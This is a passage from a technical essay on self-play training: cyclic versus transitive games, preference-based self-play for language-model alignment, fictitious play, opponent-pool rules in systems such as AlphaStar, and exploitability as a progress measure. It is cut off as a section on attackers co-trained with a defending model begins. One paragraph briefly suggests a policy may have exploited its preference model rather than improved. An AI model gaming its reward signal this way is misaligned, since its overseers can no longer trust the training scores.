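Their example of the opposite kind is the disc game. A policy is a point in the plane, v = (v₁, v₂), and its payoff against w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Differentiating with respect to v and then setting w = v gives the update (v₂, −v₁), which is always perpendicular to v. Its cross-derivatives are 1 and −1, so it fails the Jacobian test and is not the gradient of any function. The two players with losses xy and −xy produced the same rotation, but here a single policy produces it by playing itself.

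Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, and ignoring the edge of the disc, the run goes as follows.

| Step | Policy | Payoff against the previous policy | Payoff against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.75, −1) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0.25, −1.38) | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| 4 | (−0.44, −1.50) | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| 5 | (−1.19, −1.28) | 1.22 | 1.28 |
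| 6 | (−1.83, −0.69) | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| 7 | (−2.17, 0.23) | 1.91 | −0.23 |

Each policy beats the one before it by a growing margin, but the seventh loses to the initial policy. The policy also moves away from the equilibrium at (0, 0), which ties with every policy, because each finite step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle. With very small steps, the policy would circle the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance.

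### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Most games have both transitive and cyclic parts. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. A game is cyclic if each policy's payoffs average zero over a chosen population of opponents. To split a game this way, define a policy's skill h as its average payoff against that population. The transitive part of the payoff between two policies is the difference in their h, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

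Suppose policy A beats policy B by 1, B beats policy C by 1, and A ties with C. Against an even mixture of all three, A averages 1/3, B averages 0 and C averages −1/3. Based on the differences between these averages, A should beat B by 1/3, B should beat C by 1/3 and A should beat C by 2/3. Subtracting these expected margins from the actual ones leaves a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2/3.

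*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same split to preferences over language-model outputs, proves that the split is unique for a given population. If C is so rare that it hardly counts, the average scores of A and B become ½ and −½, and skill alone explains A's win over B. A skill score calculated this way summarizes results against particular opponents, and self-play doesn't necessarily raise it.

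When a policy can mix three answers freely, the self-play update is the gradient of some function exactly when the payoffs around the loop (A against B, B against C and C against A) sum to zero. That function is then a skill score. In the example above the sum is 2, so the update is not a gradient.

Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula also fail this check, though only slightly. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the win rates in excess of one half are 0.231 for A over B, 0.231 for B over C and 0.381 for A over C, so the sum is 0.231 + 0.231 − 0.381 = 0.081. These preferences are transitive, and self-play still ends with A, which does better than B or C against every opponent. If the payoff were the log-odds of winning instead of the win rate, the sum would be exactly zero. Whether a game has a cyclic part therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure winning.

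### Preference training against the policy's own samples

Several research groups have framed the training of language models as a symmetric game of this kind. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person would prefer one answer to a prompt over another. They then reward an answer for being preferred to other answers.

One motive for self-play is that a group's preferences can be cyclic even when each member's are consistent. If a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. No reward model can give the answers scores that match all three majority preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a similar population and calculate what happens when one group becomes slightly smaller.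 A policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives one answer, and a tiny change in the mix of raters switches it to another. The Nash equilibrium of the preference game gives each answer about a third of the time and shifts only slightly. How often real preferences are cyclic is a long-standing open question.

In their policy-gradient method, the weight on an answer y that the learner gives, when the opponent gives y′, is

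P(y preferred to y′) − ½ − τ log[π(y | x) / μ(y | x)]

Here μ is a fixed reference policy and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Subtracting one half leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces its noise. In self-play, the average win rate is exactly one half, so no value network is needed to estimate it.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use only the policy's own samples. The policy produces several outputs, a judge compares them, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They call this a "policy-dependent reward model". *REBEL* (2024), which adapts the method to another training algorithm, calls the same reward "iteration-dependent". The first term is more exact, because the iteration affects the reward only through the current policy. The reward is current-dependent in the idealised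 algorithm. The version run on simulated robots compares each new output with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones, some from slightly older policies, so its reward is weakly history-dependent.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) proceeds in rounds, with the previous round's policy as the opponent. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, lists the steps:

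1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A judge estimates how often each answer beats the others.
3. These estimates give each selected answer's win rate against the current policy.
4. Training produces a new policy by fitting the change in each answer's log-probability to its win rate minus one half, times a constant η.

In the two-answer case with η = 1 and p = 0.5, A has a win rate of 0.75 and B of 0.25. The log-odds of A rise by 0.5 every round, so p goes from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82. Each new policy beats its predecessor in about 55% of comparisons and a copy of itself in exactly 50%.

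The method relies on the judge to rate equivalent answers as equal. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that training degenerates when the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing, because the policy then fits noise. Its fix corrects these preferences and also pushes the model's internal representations apart. The corrected game is still constant-sum, so the policy's average win rate against a copy of itself does not change.

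### The penalty makes the return fall

The KL penalty breaks the tie between policies, and in an unexpected direction. Munos and colleagues define the penalised game symmetrically: each player pays for its own distance from μ and gains from the other's. The two penalties cancel against a copy, and the payoff is one half again. A training log, however, would normally record only the learner's own reward and its own penalty. In self-play their average is

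½ − τ · KL(π ‖ μ)

This is a fixed function of θ with its maximum at π = μ, the policy before training. In the two-answer case with an even-odds reference and τ = 0.25, the frozen-reward gradient reaches zero at p = 0.88, where the recorded return is about 0.42, down from 0.5 at the start. The policy at p = 0.88 still beats the reference 69% of the time. The untrained policy is the performative optimum and the trained one is the stable point. Here the stable point is clearly the better policy, and following the full gradient would undo the training by moving the policy back to μ.

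### Circling policies and steady averages

If preferences have a cyclic part, the policy may keep changing without getting better overall. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies in the run still approaches a Nash equilibrium, which they call a minimax winner. Their proof starts with two learners that play each other. If both begin with the same policy and use the same update rule, the symmetry of the game gives them the same losses, so they stay identical. One learner playing itself is therefore enough, and the standard two-player theorem applies to it.

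In self-play the learner's payoffs add up to zero, so its ordinary regret is the total payoff the best fixed policy would have earned against all the policies in the run. Dividing that total by the number of rounds gives the best fixed policy's payoff against the average policy. If the regret per round is 0.02, no policy can beat the average policy by more than 0.02. As training succeeds, the average policy becomes harder to beat, while the learner's return stays at zero.

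One of their experiments combines skill with cycles. A simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and the judge considers only where it ends up. The plane is divided into wedges that meet at the starting point. A position loses to positions in the next wedge around, and within a wedge, positions further from the centre win. During training, the robot learned to walk well away from the centre, and then its final position circled around it. Distance from the centre therefore works like a skill score, while direction is cyclic, as in the disc game.

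In a smaller test with three options and cyclic preferences, self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a reward model refitted throughout the run led the policy to a single option. When the researchers flipped some of the judge's verdicts at random, however, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks than training with a reward model, which averages out part of the noise.

Averaging many past policies takes a lot of storage and compute when each is a language model, so later work tries to make the latest policy converge, which a penalty can do. If the disc game also subtracted 0.25 times each policy's squared distance from the origin from its reward, the same steps of 0.5 would multiply that squared distance by 0.81 each time instead of 1.25, and the policy would spiral inwards. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges for an algorithm whose opponent is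 a blend of the current policy and μ. After T rounds, its KL divergence from the penalised game's equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1, and the proof covers only policies that can set every probability separately.

The equilibrium of the penalised game generally differs from that of the original game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) claims that the latest policy converges to the original game's equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses plain self-play for policies with shared parameters, which are closer to real networks. It proves that the latest policy converges with high probability, but its analysis also suggests that self-play may be unstable, so the paper adds a further stabilising step. According to *RSPO* (2025), most of these methods are versions of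 one algorithm for the same game.

Munos and colleagues also compared opponents on a summarisation task, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The policy trained by self-play won 79% of comparisons with a policy trained only to beat the fixed starting model. It also beat the starting model in 98% of comparisons, while the policy trained for that purpose did so in 94%. The flattening of the Elo curve would explain this, since a policy that already wins nearly every comparison learns little from more of them. But the policy with the fixed opponent may also have learned to exploit the preference model that supplied the rewards, which would not have helped it with a different judge.

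A blend of seven parts current policy to one part starting model was a better opponent than either alone, and the policy trained against it won 59% of comparisons with the self-play policy. Self-play and ordinary RLHF performed about equally well. The researchers did not tune each method separately and say they did not intend the experiment to rank the methods.

### Is the objective a moving target?

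*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues against comparing answers with the policy's own samples. Its judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two answers, and the paper turns these choices into rewards in two ways. In self-competitive ranking, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and each earns 0.1 for every other answer it beats. In anchor-guided ranking, each answer earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats, out of eight that a fixed reference policy wrote beforehand.

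They argue for fixed anchors from the gradient of the expected reward when the anchors come from the current policy. This gradient has two parts, a policy improvement term and a "baseline drift term", which arises because each update also improves the anchors. The reward for an unchanged answer can therefore fall. They conclude that the optimisation target changes with θ, and that this "moving-target objective" violates the stationarity that gradient ascent requires.

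The answer and the anchor are independent draws from the same policy, so if every comparison has a winner, the answer wins half of them. The expected reward is therefore 0.1 × 8 × ½ = 0.4 for every θ, and the frozen-reward gradient (the improvement term) and the omitted term (the drift term) cancel exactly. The reward for an unchanged answer can still change with the policy, as in the two-answer case, where the reward for A fell from 0.95 to 0.5.

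Allowing the judge to declare ties would change the expected reward but not the conclusion. The formula gives zero reward for a tie, so the expected reward would be 0.4 times the probability of no tie, which is still a fixed function of θ but no longer constant. In the two-answer case, the average reward from a single comparison would be p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where ties are rarest. The frozen-reward gradient would be 1 − p, and training would still move to p = 1. In the actual experiments, the judge has to name a winner and sees the two answers in random order, so identical answers each win half the time.

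Self-competitive ranking keeps the average reward the same in every group. Eight answers make 28 pairs with one win each, so the average is 3.5 wins per answer, or a reward of 0.35. GRPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, subtracts the group average from each reward in any case.

With on-policy anchors, the update does not match the gradient of expected return, so the usual guarantee for gradient ascent is lost. Following the true gradient would be worse, because it is zero and the policy would never change. Whether the mismatch does harm depends on the preferences. If they follow a skill score, the update raises that score, but if they have a strong cyclic part, the policy may cycle. Fixed anchors would prevent this cycling by giving the policy a fixed objective, the number of wins over the reference policy.

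Fixed anchors have a drawback too, because they distinguish less well between answers as the policy improves far beyond them. Suppose the anchors have Bradley–Terry scores of 0 and the policy's answers have scores of 5 or 6. An answer scoring 5 beats an anchor in 99.3% of comparisons and an answer scoring 6 does so in 99.8%, although the second answer would beat the first 73% of the time. If each group has four answers of each kind, and each answer is compared with eight anchors, about three quarters of groups would contain only wins, so GRPO would have no reward differences to learn from in those groups.

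Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with judges of two sizes. For a policy that reasons before answering, and with one verdict per comparison, the benchmark scores were:

| Judge | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Judge's probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| 3B | Self-competitive | 36.4 | 8.8 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
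| 3B | Anchor-guided | 35.8 | 9.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| 8B | Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| 8B | Self-competitive | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| 8B | Anchor-guided | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

Across 20 comparisons, including those without reasoning, anchor-guided ranking scored higher than self-competitive ranking in 16, but only one gap exceeded two points. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, it scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 4.2 points.

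The baseline that uses the judge's probability also depends on the current policy, because its reward is the probability that an answer beats the current policy's greedy-decoded answer. Switching from this baseline to self-competitive ranking therefore keeps the comparisons on-policy, and it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.0 and 2.9 points. Replacing the policy's own samples with fixed anchors then changed the score by −0.6 and +0.7 points.

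Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of anchor-guided ranking to its stable basis for comparison. The data are compatible with that, but the two methods differ in other ways. At these settings, anchor-guided ranking uses 64 comparisons per group and self-competitive ranking uses 28. The anchors also come from a different policy and may be easier or harder to beat. In further runs with eight verdicts per comparison, self-competitive ranking removes contradictory verdicts to force the answers into a single order, a step anchor-guided ranking doesn't need. One could isolate the effect of a changing basis for comparison by running anchor-guided ranking twice with the same judge and the same number of anchors, drawing the anchors from the reference policy in one run and from the current policy in the other.

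## Self-play against past versions

Between a copy of the current policy and a fixed set of anchors there is a third choice of opponent. Developers can save the policy at intervals during training and play it against these earlier versions. If θ₁ to θₙ are the versions from the first n rounds, the objective after round n is the average payoff against them:

Jₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [φ(θ, θ₁) + … + φ(θ, θₙ)]

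Until the next version joins the pool, the expected reward against the pool is a fixed function of θ. The frozen-reward gradient is the exact gradient of this function, because the saved versions do not change with the current θ. Over the whole run, however, the reward state is the pool, which depends on the policy's earlier parameters.

When a policy plays against its past versions, its expected return depends on the training history. Suppose two runs of rock-paper-scissors both arrive at "always scissors", with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. In the first run, the three past versions played rock, paper and paper, so scissors beats two of them and loses to one, for an average of 1/3. In the second run, they played rock, rock and paper, so the same policy averages −1/3.

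How much the pool's history matters depends on the game. If payoffs are differences in skill, the return Jₙ(θ) is the policy's skill h(θ) minus the average skill of the pool. A different history then shifts every policy's return by the same constant, which doesn't change the gradient or the optimum. If the payoff is a skill difference plus a cyclic term, only the cyclic term can make the best policy depend on the history.

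### How fast the objective moves

When version n + 1 joins the pool, the objective changes by

Jₙ₊₁(θ) − Jₙ(θ) = [φ(θ, θₙ₊₁) − Jₙ(θ)] / (n + 1)

If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the bracket is at most 2 in size, so the change is at most 2/(n + 1). The tenth version can move a policy's score by up to 0.2, and the thousandth by up to 0.002. The objective may still never settle, because doubling the length of the run replaces half the average, which can change a score by up to 1 no matter how long the run has lasted.

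Other ways of weighting the pool have different limits:

| Opponents | Largest change per new version | After 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally | 2/(n + 1) | 0.002 |
| The later half of the run, equally | about 4/n | 0.004 |
| The last 20 versions, equally | 2/20 | 0.1 |
| 80% the newest version, 20% the others | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 |

If opponents are drawn from a fixed-length window of past versions, or the newest version always gets a fixed share of the games, the objective can keep changing at the same rate indefinitely. That rate is an upper limit, and the objective changes little if each version plays almost like the one before.

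### Fictitious play

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950 for solving games by hand or by computer. In each round, a player makes the choice that would have done best on average against the opponent's past choices. In a symmetric game, two players who start with the same choice and break ties the same way always make the same choices, so one list of past choices is enough for both.

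Here are the first twelve rounds of rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock. The last column shows the total each option would have earned against all the choices so far. The player chooses the option with the highest total next, and keeps its previous choice if there is a tie.

| Round | Choice | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Total for rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
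| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 |
| 10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 3, −5, 2 |
| 11 | Rock | 2, 3, 6 | 3, −4, 1 |
| 12 | Rock | 3, 3, 6 | 3, −3, 0 |

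The choices never stop cycling, but each run of identical choices is longer than the last, with lengths of 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 rounds and so on. The total number of rounds grows much faster than the length of any single run, so the frequencies even out. After 976 rounds, the player has chosen rock 33.3% of the time, paper 36.0% and scissors 30.7%, and is about to choose scissors 78 times in a row.

By then the objective has almost stopped changing. Against this history, scissors earns 0.027 per game, paper 0.026 and rock −0.052, and all three tend to zero. The best policy still keeps switching between the three options. An objective can converge while its optimum keeps moving, because small changes are enough to reorder policies that are nearly tied.

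Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Such a game has a value, the average payoff the first player can guarantee and the second can hold the first to. Under fictitious play, the best average payoff available against either player's past choices converges to this value, so in the long run the opponent can't beat the value by exploiting them.

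The proof is by induction on the size of the game and divides the run into long stretches. If some option is never a best reply during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds. If every option is a best reply at some point in the stretch, the options' totals can't be far apart. In both cases, the gap between what the two players could have earned grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

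The proof gives very weak guarantees about speed. For rock-paper-scissors, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 per game only after about 2.6 billion rounds, whereas the run above reaches that gap in fewer than 300.

The full history matters, even though a shorter memory also produces equal frequencies in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. A player who replies only to the last choice cycles through rock, paper and scissors, playing each a third of the time. But if rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The player with the short memory still plays each choice a third of the time, and always playing rock beats that mixture by 1/3 per game. Fictitious play, which replies to the full history, would converge to the new equilibrium.

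### Outside zero-sum games

Robinson's theorem extends to some, but not all, games in which both players can gain or lose together. *Fictitious Play*, a set of course notes from 2025, lists potential games and games with two choices per player among the cases where it holds. Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample with three choices per player in 1964.

In a game of the kind he used, the first player scores a point by matching the second player's number, and the second scores by being one step ahead (2 against 1, 3 against 2, 1 against 3). Otherwise neither scores. If they start with 1 and 2, the first player's runs of the same number last 1, 6, 19, 48, 110, 243 and 529 rounds. Each run is more than twice as long as the last, so a single run always makes up a large part of the history. After 427 rounds, 61% of the first player's choices are 3, and after 956 rounds, 60% are 1. The frequencies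 never approach the equilibrium of one third each.

This limits how far the theorem applies to attackers and defenders whose rewards are not exact opposites, for example when a defender also earns reward for being helpful. The theorem also requires an exact best reply in every round, which neural networks do not achieve.

### The average and the latest policy

In games where fictitious play converges, only the average of the past choices converges. After 976 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, for example, no opponent can gain more than 0.027 per game against the average, but the latest policy is "always paper", which loses every game to scissors. If a developer trains this way and keeps only the final version, the convergence theorem doesn't apply to that policy.

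One can use the average by storing all the versions and drawing one at random for each game, or by training a single network to imitate the mixture. The policies in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) are written texts, so a language model instead condenses several past policies into one text that should represent their uniform mixture. The next policy is then a reply to that text.

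The summariser's instructions are to keep tactics that recur and to settle other differences neutrally. This works well when the versions mostly agree. But "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" share no tactics, so a faithful summary would have to be an instruction to pick one of the three at random. A summary that blended them would describe an opponent unlike any of them, and a best reply to that opponent might do badly against all three.

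### Rules for choosing past opponents

Every rule for sampling past versions as opponents defines a weighted objective, Σ wᵢ φ(θ, θᵢ), where wᵢ is the probability of playing against version i. Several well-known systems differ mainly in these weights.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to wrestle. They drew each opponent uniformly from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the newest version. The opponent is always the latest version when δ = 1 and can be any version when δ = 0. They trained wrestlers with four values of δ and matched them against each other at random points in training. The table gives average win and loss rates; the remaining games were draws.

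| δ | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (latest only) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| 0.0 (whole history) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest opponent gave the fewest wins for both bodies, but the best rule for choosing opponents differed between them. The researchers suggest that an untrained four-legged "ant" is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid simply falls over, so training games against old versions are wasted. With δ = 0.5, the oldest versions drop out as the run gets longer, so the objective follows the policy's progress but changes more slowly over time.

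The sumo game was not exactly zero-sum, because both wrestlers lost 1,000 points in a draw. Wins and losses cancel out on average when an agent plays a copy of itself, so its expected return was −1,000 times the probability of a draw. That return could rise during training only if draws became rarer, which can happen without the agent wrestling any better.

OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI built for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against the latest parameters and 20% against past versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the purpose as avoiding "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle other opponents. Each past version has a quality score qᵢ, and its probability pᵢ of being the past opponent is proportional to exp(qᵢ). When the current agent beats version i, the score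 falls:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01/(N pᵢ)

N is the number of past versions. A version's score doesn't change when the current agent loses to it. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version is chosen as the opponent, so on average a score falls in proportion to the current agent's win rate against that version. With 100 equally rated versions, the first win against one of them lowers its score by 0.01. Each further win lowers the score by slightly more, because pᵢ has fallen, and after about 50 wins that version is half as likely to be chosen, relative to the others, as it was at the start.

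If the latest opponent is treated as an exact copy of the current policy and the game is symmetric and zero-sum, the 80% of games played against it add nothing to the expected return, although they supply most of the gradient. The expected return is then a fifth of the average payoff against the past versions. Those versions keep changing, and so do their scores, which depend partly on luck in earlier games. Two runs with identical sequences of policies could therefore end up with different objectives.

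AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used what its developers called a league. DeepMind (2019) explained that even playing against a mixture of all previous strategies had not produced strong enough agents. The league's main agents used prioritised fictitious self-play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives its formula, in which xᵢ is the current policy's probability of beating version i:

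wᵢ = f(xᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ)

If f falls as xᵢ rises, the policy plays hard opponents more often. With f(x) = (1 − x)², for example, three past versions that it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time make up 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

The sampling weights now depend on the current policy, so training return can fall while the policy improves. Suppose there are two past versions, and the policy beats the first 50% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Its training win rate is 28%. If it learns to beat the first version 80% of the time and still beats the second 20% of the time, its training win rate drops to 24%, because it now meets the second version much more often.

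While the pool stays the same, the update still moves the policy in the direction that lowers the sum of its cubed loss rates, Σ (1 − xᵢ)³. This is because training treats the weights as constants, which makes the update proportional to Σ (1 − xᵢ)² ∇xᵢ. Cubing makes a 90% loss rate count 27 times as much as a 30% loss rate. The rule therefore trains the policy mostly against its worst matchups, although the recorded return does not show this.

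AlphaStar's league also contained exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses. Some trained only against the current main agents and others against the whole league. A pool of a policy's own past versions contains only strategies that the policy once used, and exploiters add others. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. But researchers later found that its main agent was vulnerable to some uncommon counter-strategies.

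Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, compute the weights from a payoff table:

1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. Compute a mixture of the pool's policies from this table, for example its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to that mixture.
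4. Add the new policy to the pool and repeat.

Weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play, while putting all the weight on the newest makes each policy a response to the one before it. With equilibrium weights, rock-paper-scissors takes three policies. Starting from rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of a game between rock and paper is always paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is one third each, and no new policy can beat it. Adding more copies of rock would not change the objective under equilibrium weights, but would shift an equal-weight average towards rock. Computing the equilibrium weights requires a payoff table that covers every pair of policies.

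Recent systems still combine these ideas. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing system that draws 75% of opponents from the learner's own checkpoints, favouring recent ones, and 25% from 20 fixed policies, so a quarter of its objective is a fixed function of θ. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a method that picks the latest checkpoint with a set probability and otherwise samples uniformly from earlier ones. The paper's reason is that a copy of the current policy gives a "continuously moving training objective".

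Training against past versions does not always help. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current policy outperformed training against saved checkpoints by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points with PPO and 3.7 to 6.1 points with a second algorithm. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make training less targeted. That fits a game in which skill matters more than cycles, but the comparison doesn't measure how cyclic Big 2 is.

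### Language models that play games

Since 2025, several groups have used self-play on simple games to train language models to reason. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game. They also trained models against fixed opponents, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and recorded these win rates:

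| Training step | Fixed-opponent run, against Gemini | Self-play run, against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the rising figures as a sign that the first model was exploiting Gemini instead of continuing to learn. The win rates alone can't show this, since a model that was learning to play well would also win more often against a fixed opponent. The steady figures in the last column don't show continued learning either, because a policy that had stopped changing would score 50%.

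If skill alone decided these games and the three figures were typical, these small leads would add up to a win rate of about 83% over the starting model by step 384. If the policy were cycling, the final model might have no advantage over the starting model. Playing the two models against each other would distinguish these possibilities.

Tests outside training provide better evidence. On reasoning benchmarks, models trained against a fixed language model opponent improved at first and then levelled off below the self-play model, while training against random moves made the model collapse. Self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across eight benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

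Training against the fixed opponent may have worked less well partly because that opponent was too strong. At step 16, the learner had not won any recorded game against Gemini, and a learner that always loses gets no reward differences to learn from. An easier fixed opponent, or a pool of past versions, might have avoided this. The experiment therefore supports matching the opponent's level to the learner's, but doesn't show that the opponent has to change at every step.

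*MARSHAL* (2025) made a similar comparison with fixed expert opponents. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against the expert did better at the game than one trained by self-play, with normalised returns of 88.0 versus 75.3 when moving first. It did worse at Connect Four, which neither model had trained on, with 20.4 versus 30.7, but the expert-trained model did better at Kuhn poker when moving second.

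The results were more extreme for models trained on Kuhn poker. The expert-trained model nearly matched self-play on poker when moving first (76.2 against 79.0) but scored zero on every other game. *MARSHAL* attributes this to overfitting. But the model scored zero even in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, which suggests a broader loss of ability than overfitting to one opponent would cause.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SPIRAL, increased the variety of games instead of opponents. It used a language model to write 26 new games, then expanded these and the three originals into 336 variants. The learner plays a copy of itself, and the paper states explicitly that no gradient passes through the copy. It defines the objective separately for each seat because the return averaged over both seats is always zero.

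Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play on these games raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Most of the gain therefore came from the imitation stage, which used no reward. Whether a wide range of games helps is also a separate question from whether a changing opponent helps.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared four schedules for choosing opponents from a pool of models that compete on mathematics problems. All four scored higher (0.861 to 0.878) than training a single model (0.857). But three schedules ran for two iterations and the fourth for eight, so their ranking is weak evidence of which schedule is best.

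### Measuring progress when training return does not

Since return against a copy is flat and return against a changing pool can fall as the policy improves, developers need other measurements. The simplest is return against a fixed set of opponents, which is a fixed function of θ. Liu and colleagues tested against a fixed opponent, the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that the average win rate over six games rose from 18.7% for the base model to 59.5% after self-play on all three training games.

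Fixed opponents can be too weak to distinguish between good policies, and they can penalise changes that help against other opponents. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) trained policies with four methods on a fighting game chosen for its cyclic strategies. All four reached win rates of about 85% to 95% against an opponent that moved at random. As the policies improved, they became more reactive and attacked less often, so they did not keep a high win rate against an opponent that stood still.

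A cross-play table, in which every policy plays every other, needs no outside opponents. It can reveal cycles, but its averages depend on which policies it includes, and a weakness stays hidden if no policy in the table attacks it.

Exploitability measures such weaknesses directly. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it is the highest average payoff that any opponent can get against the policy. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, and an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors has an exploitability of 0. Like the score against a fixed set of opponents, exploitability is a fixed function of θ and does not depend on the policy's history.

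McDonald and colleagues measured both cross-play and exploitability, and the two measures ranked the methods differently. One method, EMAgnet, penalises a policy for moving away from a running average of its past weights. It beat both versions of PPO head to head, but opponents trained specifically against it earned higher returns than those trained against any other method. Prioritised fictitious self-play beat all the other methods head to head, yet its exploitability did not differ significantly from that of PPO. The researchers had tuned all the methods only roughly, so these results are better evidence of how the measures differ than of which method is best.

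Exploitability cannot be computed exactly in large games, so researchers estimate it by freezing a policy and training an opponent against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents earned about 1.0 per round against an early checkpoint and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly clearly improved during self-play, but the training return would not have shown this.

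The results are less consistent for language models. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) trained two models on five games against three pools of opponents. Measured exploitability was lower than the original model's in five of the ten cases, the same in one and higher in four.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how well a policy exploits weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that picks each move with equal probability has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Estimating exploitability by training an opponent gives only a lower bound, because a better opponent might score higher. A low estimate can mean that the policy is robust or that the search for its weaknesses stopped too early. The latter happened with Go programs that seemed superhuman until researchers trained adversaries against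 them.

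## Attackers trained together with the model they attack

Exploitability measures what the best possible opponent could gain against a frozen policy. The same idea applies to a language model that trains alongside an attacker. Let θ be the defender's parameters and ψ the attacker's. The defender's return against the present attacker is F(θ, ψ), which changes whenever the attacker does. Its robust value is its expected return against the worst attacker in a fixed class Ψ:

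V(θ) = min F(θ, ψ), where ψ ranges over Ψ

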